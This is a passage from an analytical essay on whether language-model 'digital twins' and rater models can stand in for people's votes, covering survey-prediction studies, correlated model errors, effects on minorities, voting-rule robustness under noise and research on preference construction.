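This is 70% for the German panel's correlation of 0.590 and 56% for the new subjects' 0.197, where chance would give 50%. The decline looks much smaller when measured by closeness, which fell from 78.8% to 74.8% between the two studies. The studies differ in country, language model and type of question, so the change of subject may not explain the whole drop.

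Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested how well twins based on one set of surveys predict answers to another. They used a Dutch panel whose members answer regular questionnaires on health, work, politics, religion and family, and one-off surveys on particular topics. In one test, the twins of 500 people had to predict answers to the regular questionnaires from earlier answers to the one-off surveys. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts such as age and income, and 53.1% when it also had a summary of the person's past answers and the passages most relevant to the question. The past answers added 2.4 points over the background facts alone. In Park and colleagues' study, where the twins had seen much more closely related material, interviews and survey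 answers added 12.4 points.

Some of the one-off surveys probably touched on the same subjects as the regular questionnaires, so this test is milder than Peng and colleagues'. Even so, the twins mostly failed to show which people resembled one another. Jia and colleagues grouped the panel members by their real answers, then by their twins' answers. In nearly all versions of the test, the two groupings overlapped no more than expected by chance. Consultation platforms that use inferred votes to identify opinion groups may therefore get those groups wrong, although they also have real votes on related proposals to work with.

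In Jia and colleagues' data, the distribution of twins' answers came closest to the real one on family, religion, and politics and values, but Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political questions than for others. Both findings can be true, because the twins may reproduce how many people hold each political view without predicting which people hold it, which a rater model has to do.

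### When the default is wrong

A language model's default answer can differ from the average person's. Zhang and Ma used a choice about a vaccine to test twins for *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal or greater harm from failing to act. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the twins' refusal rate was between 0.2% and 9.4% for the five models whose rates the researchers list. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more willing than the people they modeled to pay taxes for everyone's health care, and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. A group might want to vote on questions like these.

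Famous questions can hide the problem, because a language model may have read about them. For example, people tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed this effect strongly in a classic, widely described experiment, but not in a new one that Peng and colleagues designed. High accuracy on a long-established survey may therefore partly reflect what the model has read about the survey's results.

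Researchers can rule this out by registering predictions before anyone answers. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues did so in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), for a survey of Baltimore and its surrounding county. They built simulated respondents from 1,271 people's answers in 2025 and had GPT-4.1 predict the replies to 22 questions that were new in 2026. The predictions ranked the questions by average answer in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Some individual predictions were badly wrong. The model predicted that 64% of residents would say they had opened their windows in the past day, but only 37.5% did, so a majority vote based on the prediction would have had the wrong result. The 2026 survey drew a fresh sample of residents, so the experiment tests predictions about groups and cannot show how often a simulation matched the person it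 was based on.

Results from the polling firm Verasight support this. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. They were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if simulations fail. Several of Park's co-authors have the opposite interest because they founded or own shares in companies that sell simulations.

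### Whether newer models help

Park and colleagues ran the same tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and with Claude Opus 5.5. With interviews and survey answers, exact matches rose from 68.3% with GPT-4o to 72.8% with Claude Opus 5.5. The demographic twins improved by almost as much, from 56.2% to 60.4%. The advantage of using interviews and survey answers was therefore nearly the same, at 12.1 points with GPT-4o and 12.4 with Claude Opus 5.5. Keeping that advantage is some progress, because the newer model started closer to the limit set by people's own consistency. But most of the improvement came from better guesses about people in general.

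Newer models still had trouble predicting choices in the money games. Twins with full personal data had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for the demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the sample's average choice for everyone. People repeating the games two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21, so there was room to do better. In just 5.5% of cases, Claude found something in the interview transcript from which it could infer how the person would play.

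There is less evidence on how newer models perform on new subjects. Peng and colleagues tested several alternatives to GPT-4.1, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall. Their best result came from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off, which raised the correlation to 0.232. All of these models now have stronger successors. Jia and colleagues tested more recent models and found only small differences between them. With the best selection of past answers, exact matches ranged from 51.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 53.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, but both are small, cheap models.

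Zhang and Ma checked whether twins reproduced 16 effects of framing, context and bias found in the Twin-2K-500 participants. Five of the models reproduced five to seven of the effects, while the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11, which is a sign of progress. A model that imitates typical human mistakes makes more realistic default predictions, but it may still fail to predict which people make those mistakes.

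None of these studies gave one of the newest models a long interview with a person and then asked it about subjects that the interview didn't cover. The closest evidence is that Park and colleagues' interview twins did five points better than demographic twins on questions whose answers the transcripts neither stated nor implied. This suggests that a strong model can extrapolate to some extent from one opinion to another. But the questions still came from a well-known survey, and the demographic twins were given only a few facts about each person.

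The most discouraging result comes largely from old models. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as those people would. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate than the model's own default or a guess based on the general population, and adding more posts did not reliably help. A newer model might infer more from the same text. GPT-4 could often produce fitting answers when given a person's actual trait scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so its difficulty was mainly in working out personality from posts. Anyone building rater models from messages or browsing records, to spare people an interview, would face the same difficulty.

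### Whose answers the models miss

Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education, moderate political views, and moderate attendance at religious services. If such twins voted, the people they misrepresented most often would include those who already have less influence.

Richer personal data can reduce these differences. In Park and colleagues' study, the demographic twins were 7.9 points more accurate for the best-predicted political group than for the worst-predicted. With interviews and survey answers, the gap fell to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently these groups repeated their own answers. The gap between education levels shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7. One gap, between people who attend religious services more and less often, grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

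Whether language models misrepresent conservatives in particular is less clear. Pew Research Center reports that simulations have more trouble with Republican views than with Democratic ones. In Baltimore, Bafna and colleagues' simulations could not predict which new questions would divide conservatives from liberals (rank correlation 0.08). But the two groups barely differed on these questions, about topics such as local shops and open windows, and even the rankings from two random halves of the real respondents correlated at only 0.35. Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean in their twins' political answers.

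More generally, models tend to be less accurate for people with unusual answers. Jia and colleagues found little difference in accuracy by gender, age or type of household, but their twins did worst for people whose combination of answers was rare, and on questions that divided the panel most. Di Cursi and colleagues found that personality predictions were most reliable for people near the middle of each trait and often poor for those with very high or very low scores. Zhang and Ma's twins predicted too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones.

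A model should produce this pattern if it gives a typical answer whenever it has little relevant data about a person, because typical answers suit typical people. An audit by age or gender can miss the problem, because a model may be equally accurate for men and women while getting most of its votes wrong for the few men and women who disagree with the majority.

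## Whether combining many predictions cancels their errors

Prediction errors in a virtual democracy cancel only if they point in different directions. For example, if one rater model wrongly votes for A and another wrongly votes for B, the total doesn't change. When errors do cancel, a virtual democracy can get the right result from many wrong predictions, so its defenders can trust the count while accepting that models often misjudge individuals.

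### Errors scattered around each rater's own ranking

Kahng and colleagues make the best theoretical case for cancellation. They asked which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on the raters' true rankings. To describe how predictions go wrong, they adapted a model that the statistician Colin Mallows published in 1957.

In the *Mallows model*, a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from the correct one. The distance $d$ between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite orders. If a rater's true ranking is $\sigma^*$, the chance that the model predicts the ranking $\sigma$ is

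$$P(\sigma\mid\sigma^*)=\frac{\phi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z},$$

where $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of noise, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a rater whose true ranking is a, b, c, a noise level of $\phi=0.5$ gives these chances:

| Predicted ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 38% |
| b, a, c or a, c, b | 1 | 19% each |
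| b, c, a or c, a, b | 2 | 10% each |
| c, b, a | 3 | 5% |

Statisticians usually apply the Mallows model to cases where one ranking is correct for everyone. Kahng and colleagues instead gave each rater their own true ranking and assumed that the predictions for that rater scatter around it.

Nobody can observe $\phi$ directly, but developers can measure how often a rater model puts two options in the right order. Kahng and colleagues call this rate $\beta$ and put it at about 0.9 for the food charity, somewhat above the 83% average that Lee and colleagues reported. If the two options were always neighbours in the rater's ranking, $\beta$ would equal $1/(1+\phi)$, and an accuracy of 0.9 would mean $\phi=0.11$. That would be too optimistic. Most pairs of recipients lie far apart in a ranking of hundreds, and distant pairs are easier to put in order. Kahng and colleagues therefore assume that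 the measured accuracy applies to the rater's first choice and the option in position $\kappa$. They prove that

$$\beta=\frac{\kappa}{1-\phi^{\kappa}}-\frac{\kappa-1}{1-\phi^{\kappa-1}}.$$

With $\beta=0.9$, the noise level is 0.11 if $\kappa$ is 2, about 0.71 if $\kappa$ is 10 and about 0.85 if $\kappa$ is 20, so the same accuracy can occur with very different amounts of noise. Kahng and colleagues use the assumption because it lets them prove results that hold for any $\kappa$, and they don't present it as realistic.

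### Why a clear lead survives under the Borda count

Their main theorem concerns two options whose true Borda scores differ by at least $2s$ points per voter. If $s$ is at least $T\kappa\log\kappa$, the Borda count on the predicted rankings puts the two options in the right order with a probability of at least

$$1-\varepsilon^{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of voters. The user can choose any positive $\varepsilon$, and the constant $T$ depends only on $\varepsilon$ and the accuracy $\beta$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and the charity's 23 models, the chance of a swap would be at most one in eight million. But the theorem gives no value for $T$, so it does not tell the charity how big a lead must be to qualify.

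The proof first bounds the error in a single prediction. Under the Mallows model, the chance that an option drops $s$ or more places below its true position is at most $\phi^s/(1-\phi)$, which shrinks quickly as $s$ grows. For the option to lose $s$ points per voter, its drops across the $n$ predicted rankings must add up to $ns$ places. Because the errors are independent, the chance of any particular pattern of drops is the product of the separate chances. This product is so small that the total chance remains small even though many patterns add up to $ns$. Two options that start $2s$ points per voter apart can trade places only if at least one of them moves by $s$, so a swap is very unlikely.

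Kahng and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 voters and 40 options, at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.9. In one version, all the voters' true rankings clustered around a common order. In others, about 30% or half of the rankings clustered around the reverse order. The researchers repeatedly drew noisy predictions and recorded how often the Borda count swapped a pair of options.

When the voters shared a common order, no pair of options swapped places at noise levels up to 0.3, and at 0.4 even the closest pairs swapped less than 1% of the time. At high noise levels, nearly tied options often swapped. In every version, the error rate fell quickly as the true gap in scores widened. A one-point lead, like the one in the earlier seven-voter example, would still be unsafe.

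### How majority rules can fail under the same noise

The second theorem covers voting rules that return the order set by head-to-head majorities whenever those majorities rank all the options consistently. These rules include the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine and Habermolt use. Kahng and colleagues prove that, for any noise level between 0 and 1 and any number of options greater than two, some electorates have large, consistent majorities that the predictions will almost certainly get wrong.

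Take ten options and a noise level of 0.5. Suppose 60% of voters rank $x$ first and $y$ second, while the other 40% rank $y$ first and $x$ last. Voters in the first group see $x$ and $y$ as neighbours, so their models swap the two a third of the time. In the second group the two options are at opposite ends, and the models swap them less than 1% of the time. The predicted share of voters who prefer $x$ to $y$ is therefore

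$$0.6\times\tfrac{2}{3}+0.4\times 0.008\approx 0.40.$$

A 60% majority for $x$ has become a 60% majority for $y$, and adding voters makes this outcome more certain. The rest of the proof shows that the predicted majorities will probably still form a consistent order. Every rule in the family must then return that order, which is wrong.

The errors in this example don't cancel, even though they are independent and each rater's true ranking is the most likely prediction. This is because a rater's preference between neighbouring options is easier to mispredict than their preference between the top and bottom options.

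The Borda count avoids the mistake, but it does not protect the majority, since it puts $y$ ahead of $x$ even on the true rankings, with 8.4 points per voter to 5.4. Robustness here means that a rule gives the same answer on predictions as it would on real votes. A group that wants majorities to decide should not adopt the Borda count just because it copes better with noise. Kahng and colleagues caution that the two theorems measure the gap between options differently, so they are not directly comparable. The second theorem shows that bad cases exist, but not how often they occur.

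### When the models misread one side more often

If there are only two options, the Borda count and a majority vote give the same result. Under the Mallows model, every rater model then has the same chance of error, whichever option its rater prefers, but the error rates of real models may differ.

Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 voters favour A and the rest favour B, and the models predict 80% of the votes correctly. The predicted winner depends on whose votes the models get wrong.

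| | Both sides misread equally often | A's side misread more often |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters counted for B | 1,200 (20%) | 1,800 (30%) |
| B's supporters counted for A | 800 (20%) | 200 (5%) |
| Correct predictions | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Predicted votes for A | 5,600 (56%) | 4,400 (44%) |

A wins in the first case, with a reduced lead, and loses in the second. In general, let $p$ be A's true share of the vote, and suppose the models misread a fraction $a$ of A's supporters and $b$ of B's. A's predicted share is

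$$p(1-a)+(1-p)b.$$

This equals $p$ only if $pa=(1-p)b$, which means that the models misread the same number of people in each direction.

Adding more voters does not help. With 100 voters in the same proportions, A would still win the second case about 4% of the time by chance. With 10,000 voters that would almost never happen, because A's share of the vote gets closer to 44% as the number of voters grows. A reader who knows that the models are 80% accurate, but not the direction of their errors, can infer only that A's predicted share is within 20 points of its true share. A would therefore need more than 70% real support to be sure of winning.

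Errors can also fail to cancel because they are correlated. If the errors of any two rater models have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging $n$ of them reduces the noise only as much as averaging

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors would. With a correlation of just 0.05, 10,000 models are worth about 20 independent ones.

The errors of the food charity's models are closer to independent than most. Researchers fitted each model to one person's choices, so errors from having too few comparisons probably differ from person to person. But every model leaves out the type of organisation. If most raters would favour shelters, their models would all be wrong in the same direction, so combining the predictions would not cancel these errors.

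### Filling in votes on consultation platforms

Lequeu and colleagues tested how preference inference affects the overall picture of a group's views. They used 14 consultations: seven from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org, another consultation platform. The largest, about the future of Europe, had 54,421 participants and 4,366 proposals in 22 languages. The average participant voted on about 16 proposals, so a program that predicted every missing vote would supply more than 99% of the votes.

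Polis fills in a missing vote with the average vote on that proposal. The researchers tested more elaborate methods. Some matched participants with similar voting records, some compared the wording of proposals, and others did both. On three of the consultations, the researchers also used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to predict each person's votes from their earlier ones. They set aside a random 15% of the votes in each consultation for the test.

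They scored individual predictions by *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of two success rates, one for votes in favour and one for votes against. This score can miss one-sided errors. In the example with 10,000 voters, the models that make A lose have a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, while those that pick the right winner have only 80%. The researchers therefore added three main measures of the collective result:

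- *Plausible approval rates.* The real votes on a proposal give a 95% confidence interval for its approval rate. The measure is the share of proposals whose approval rate still lies in this interval after the program has filled the gaps. The target is 0.95.
- *Group distortion.* For each proposal, the researchers compare predicted and real approval within groups, such as age groups or political camps. They take the error for the worst-hit group and average these errors over proposals.
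- *Stable communities.* This measures whether participants who voted alike still fall into the same clusters after the program has filled the gaps. A score of 100 means identical clusters, and 0 is what chance would produce.

A method's accuracy only weakly predicted how well it preserved the collective result. Across methods and consultations, balanced accuracy explained only 5% of the variation in plausible approval rates, 13% in distortion between political groups and 14% in stable communities. The most accurate method, a neural network that treats the votes as links between people and proposals, came fifth on two of these measures and sixth on the other.

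No method reached the 0.95 target on any consultation. The lowest average group distortion was 21.7 percentage points, which could make a group's 60% approval look like 38%. The best average score for stable communities was 22.9 out of 100. Giving the methods more votes per participant improved accuracy and reduced group distortion, but barely affected the other two measures. The researchers concluded that some of the problems come from the methods themselves, not the shortage of votes.

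Rounding is one likely cause, because the methods fill every gap with a yes or no. Suppose 70% of the people with a certain voting record support a proposal, and the program cannot tell them apart. Its best guess for each person is yes, which is right 70% of the time, but the group's predicted approval is then 100%. Counting each person as 0.7 of a yes vote, much as Noothigattu and colleagues did, would keep the total at 70%.

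The test compares predictions with real votes, which makes it stronger than tests on simulated voters. But people who skipped a proposal may differ from those who voted on it, and some may have no opinion about it, so the test cannot show whether predictions of the missing votes are right. The researchers also withheld individual votes rather than whole proposals, so the methods could usually learn from other participants' votes on the same proposal. Votes on a proposal that nobody has voted on yet would be harder to predict.

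The confidence interval used in the collective measures treats the people who voted on a proposal as a random sample of all participants. If they are not, even perfect predictions could fall outside it. Filling every gap with the proposal's average would always give a result inside the interval, but it would reveal nothing about individuals.

The 21.7-point figure comes from the three consultations with data on participants' backgrounds. Two of them had only about six votes per proposal, which leaves roughly one per proposal in the test set. One wrong prediction can therefore change a group's approval greatly, and the measure is based on the worst-hit group. Even if the average excludes the proposals with the fewest votes, some of the 21.7 points is probably noise. Such noise also weakens correlations, so accuracy may matter more for group distortion than the $R^2$ of 0.13 suggests. Noise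 is a weaker explanation for the failure to reach plausible approval rates, because the researchers calculated those rates from all the votes.

### Why language models tend to err together

Digital twins usually share a single language model, so if that model is wrong about how people in general see an issue, the same error is likely to appear in thousands of twins.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 twins from participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each twin received 31 facts about its person, including age, education, income and 21 answers about personal values. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then answered 15 other questions from the survey.

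Averaging the answers of 14,000 twins did not cancel their individual errors. The twins' averages differed from those of the people by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini, averaged over the questions. The two models erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions. In the survey, 55% of people said they were hardly or not at all interested in politics, but only 5% of the Gemini twins and 8% of the GPT-5-mini twins said so. A vote among the twins on this question would therefore have had the opposite result.

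The language models relied too heavily on facts that resembled the question. On whether governments should reduce income differences, people's views on equal treatment accounted for 14% of the predictable variation in their own answers, but 48% in Gemini's predictions and 67% in GPT-5-mini's. Some people who care about equal treatment oppose redistribution. A model that predicts support from everyone who cares about equal treatment makes the same mistake about each of these opponents.

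Both language models in this study were small and are now dated, and the twins had no earlier answers on the subjects they were asked about. Newer models don't make independent errors either. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model received a description of a population and estimated what percentage of it would choose each answer. A model is worth $r$ respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of $r$ randomly chosen people.

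On 961 questions from older surveys, the best model was as accurate as a poll of 23 people. All 16 models combined would have matched a poll of 207 people if their errors had been unrelated, but they matched a poll of only 25. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained, the best model matched a poll of 49 people and all 16 combined matched a poll of 50. For a question that splits people 60 to 40, a poll of 49 people is typically off by about seven points.

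When the strongest model in the study missed by more than five points, the second strongest missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Assigning different language models to different raters would therefore do little to make their errors independent, and agreement between the two models is weak evidence that they are right. Simulating 16 individuals was not consistently more accurate than asking a model for the percentages directly. The models had no personal records to work from, so these results mainly show how accurate a twin's default predictions are when its rater's data are uninformative.

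Language models share errors on other tasks too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models labelled 1,000 items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more on their mistakes, so using better models will not necessarily make the errors more independent.

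Shared errors do cancel in some comparisons. If a model overstates support for a tax by ten points in both Germany and Poland, it still gets the difference between the countries right. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured such errors in six older models, using 60 questions and 12 countries. The models shared 58% of the variation in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. But a group deciding whether a proposal passes needs to know the level of support, which these errors distort. A choice between two proposals is safer if the model overrates both equally.

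The defenders' best evidence comes from such choices. In the Brazilian experiment, Gudiño-Rosero had language models predict people's choices from facts such as age and political leaning, without seeing those people's answers. The best of six models was right 77% of the time. Gudiño-Rosero then took a random 5% of the 267 participants, about 13 people, and ranked the policies by how often they chose them. This ranking explained only about 30% of the variation in how often the whole group chose each policy. Adding predicted choices for another fifth of the participants raised the figure to about 75%. With a sample of a quarter of the participants, the predictions added seven to ten percentage points.

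So predictions that are often wrong about individuals can improve an estimate for the group. However, the biggest gain was over a sample of only 13 people, who had already judged the same policies. The measure reflects how well the two sets of scores match overall, so it cannot show whether the models would pick the right winner in a close contest. Letting the six models vote on each prediction did no better than using one, which fits the evidence that they share errors. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found that a sample of real votes can correct much of a shared error. The group must then still ask some of its members to vote.

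### What happens to minorities

Language models lean towards typical answers, so when they make errors, they often put people with unusual views in the majority. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people hold a minority view, and the models misclassify 80 of them and 20 of the other 800. The models are then 90% accurate, but they predict a minority share of 14% instead of 20%.

That matters under voting rules that share out influence, though it may not in a simple majority vote, which the minority would have lost anyway. In generative social choice, for example, a fifth of the group is just large enough to claim one of five statements, and the minority would lose that claim if these predictions were used. Predictions can also understate a minority's size much more than this. In Suchecki and Florès's data, 20% of people were not at all interested in politics, but the twins gave that answer only 0.1% of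 the time.

Errors that are equally common on both sides have the opposite effect, making the minority look larger than it is. If the models misclassify 10% of a 200-person minority and 10% of an 800-person majority, they count 260 people as holding the minority view, including 80 who do not.

The models are also wrong more often about some groups than others. All six of Gudiño-Rosero's models were less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education, even when trained on equal numbers from each group. On a proposal that divides liberals from conservatives, this could produce the one-sided errors that made A lose. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 language models with a large American election survey and also found weaknesses in their predictions for subgroups. The best model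 in Bang and colleagues' study was equivalent to only 13 to 17 respondents on the survey collections covering populations with less presence online, such as those of Africa and Latin America.

Making the models equally accurate for every group would not solve the problem. Lequeu and colleagues give the example of two groups, one that supports the first of two proposals and opposes the second, and another that does the reverse. If a model predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups, it is equally wrong about everyone. An audit that compared accuracy between the groups would find no disparity, even though the predictions show no disagreement between them.

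## Whether a preference exists before the question is asked

Every accuracy figure so far compares a prediction with an answer a person gave when asked. But if a rater forms a view only when asked, there is no existing view for a model to match, and it can at best predict the view the rater would form.

Psychologists use the term *preference construction* for forming a preference while answering a question. The question's wording, its context and the other options all influence the preference. The idea grew out of experiments in which people contradicted themselves about simple bets.

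### One pair of bets, two rankings

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students about pairs of bets with nearly the same average payout. One pair was:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | +$4 (99% chance) | −$1 (1%) | $3.95 |
| Long shot | +$16 (33%) | −$2 (67%) | $3.94 |

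The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for a ticket to play each one. Someone with a single ranking of the bets should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 students (73%) put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

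Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use the information differently when pricing bets than when choosing between them. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win, here $4 or $16, and adjust it downwards. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment, but the long shot needs a large one, and people adjust too little. On average, the students priced long shots $3.56 above their average payout. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point, so the amount to win has less influence.

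Careless mistakes cannot account for this. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability $p$, makes a mistake when choosing with probability $r$, and makes a mistake when pricing with probability $s$. The chance of choosing the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher is

$$p(1-r)s+(1-p)r(1-s),$$

and the chance of the opposite reversal is

$$p\,r(1-s)+(1-p)(1-r)s.$$

The value of $p$ that comes closest to fitting the data is one half, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally likely whatever the error rates. But 42.5% of the students' responses were reversals in which the long shot got the higher price, and only 3.1% were reversals in the other direction.

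The reversals persisted when money was at stake. Fourteen students gave each answer three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Eleven reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who had judged a version of the pair above, with points in place of dollars. He chose the safe bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

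Someone with these preferences is easy to exploit. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and own neither bet, and the experimenter could repeat the trades.

Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then set out to discredit the result. They paid people for good decisions, allowed them to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted.

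### Noise, wording or no answer yet

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, concluded more broadly from this research that people construct their preferences on the spot, rather than reading them off a "master list", when they face options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, operations or environmental policies. He borrows a story about three baseball umpires to illustrate this. One calls pitches as he sees them and another calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them," which matches Slovic's account of these preferences.

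Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- *Answers are noisy.* People have settled preferences but sometimes report them wrongly, through haste or a slip. A model should aim for a person's usual answer, and repeating the question makes it clearer what that is.
- *Answers depend on how somebody asks.* People answer each version of a question steadily, but answer different versions differently. A model may predict every one of these answers, but none has a special claim to be the person's preference.
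- *No answer exists until the person thinks.* A model can predict only what the person would say after some process of thinking that has not happened.

Most rater models treat inconsistent answers as noise. The linear random-utility model, for instance, puts every inconsistency into its random term. That is a mistake if the wording of a question affects the answers, because averaging many answers to one version does not show how people would answer another.

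Slovic describes an experiment in which people's preference between two road safety programmes depended on how they were asked. One programme would save more lives, but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people did a matching task, in which one figure was missing and they filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. The researchers inferred from these values which programme each person would favour, and only 4% favoured the one that saved more lives. Choosing seems to draw attention to whatever matters most, while matching makes people weigh one quantity against another. A city relying on rater models would therefore adopt the programme that saves more lives if it trained them on choices, but the other programme if it trained them on matching.

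If the same effect occurred at the food charity, participants would have given their most important feature more weight in their comparisons than in their handwritten rules.

Preference reversals are strong evidence that people's answers depend on how they are asked. They are weaker evidence that people have no answer beforehand, because a gambler could have two settled habits, one for choosing and one for pricing. The student who priced the safe bet at exactly 400 points three times seems to fit that description. Reversals are also fairly predictable, so a model could forecast them even if the gambler had never thought about the bets. But if people form their preferences only when asked, a correct forecast would show how a person responds to a certain question, not what the person wants.

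Better evidence of missing preferences would come from people who change their minds while they think, would rather not decide, or start with no view and end with one.

### Putting the same moral question twenty times

Virtual democracy usually learns from moral choices, not bets. Several of the researchers who suggested in 2017 that models might vote, including Vincent Conitzer and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, have since tested how steady such choices are. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. The main study had ten sessions over two weeks with 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 52 people who completed at least half of the comparisons. One of the harder pairs was:

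| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient A received 52.9% of the choices. On average, people gave their more frequent answer 86.4% of the time, so even a perfect model of each person's usual answer would be wrong about one time in seven. The 86.4% figure also makes people seem more consistent than they were, since someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would score about 59% on this measure. The other two hard pairs gave similar results, and only five of the 52 people answered all six pairs the same way every time. On three easy pairs, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. In a smaller study with simpler descriptions, 19 people gave their usual answer to the harder pairs about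 90 to 95% of the time.

Haste does not explain the changes. People took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer to the pair above, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. People's answers varied most when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Settled weights with some random noise would produce this pattern, but so would working out each close case afresh.

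Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session. Models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The models of different people used all their sessions and those of the same person used only one each, so the six-point gap doesn't reliably show that people agree with themselves on another day only slightly more than they agree with strangers. Even when sessions were generated by a fixed rule applied without error, their models agreed only 88.6% of the time. Too little data per session therefore accounts for over half of the disagreement between models of the same person, and the rest could be noise or real change.

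Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Models of the least steady people, whose answers and fitted weights both varied, had error rates 16 percentage points higher than models of the steadiest. In three of four tests, errors for the least steady group also tended to increase with the number of questions since training. The sessions were only days apart, and views may shift more over months.

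In *Moral Change or Noise?*, about half of the participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taking shortcuts, in which case a model should learn from their early answers, or they may have worked out what they cared about, in which case it should learn from the late ones. Their choices look the same either way, so the paper concludes that models need people's reasons as well as their choices.

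### Changing one's mind in the middle of a sentence

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) report some of those reasons from interviews with 20 members of the American public. The interviewers asked which facts about a patient should matter, then had people talk through three choices between patients. Two of these choices came from pairs on which people had wavered in the earlier study.

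Four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether a fact mattered while explaining their view. One had said that a patient's working hours were irrelevant, but when choosing between two patients began to treat them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six people were unsure of their decisions, and some said that more information could change them. Another admitted, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision", after choosing a patient with a dependent.

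The reason that moved the person with the working hours seems to have occurred to them during the conversation, so it is hard to say they had misreported a settled preference. An interviewer who keeps asking for reasons may prompt such changes of mind, so four in 20 is a poor guide to how often they happen elsewhere. But people discussing a public decision also ask one another for reasons.

The interviews also revealed steady principles that a weighted sum cannot represent. One person treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether there is one child or two. Half of the participants used a threshold or some other non-linear rule. A linear model fitted to such people would make errors that look like inconsistency in the rater. An answer the model cannot explain therefore does not always mean that the rater constructed the preference when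 asked.

### People who would rather toss a coin

Surveys that allow only two answers cannot show whether someone has no preference. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups to make 15 choices between kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient. The 62 in the other could also decide by flipping a coin, and they did so in 30% of their answers.

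| | Patient with more votes | Patient with fewer votes | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Allowed to flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

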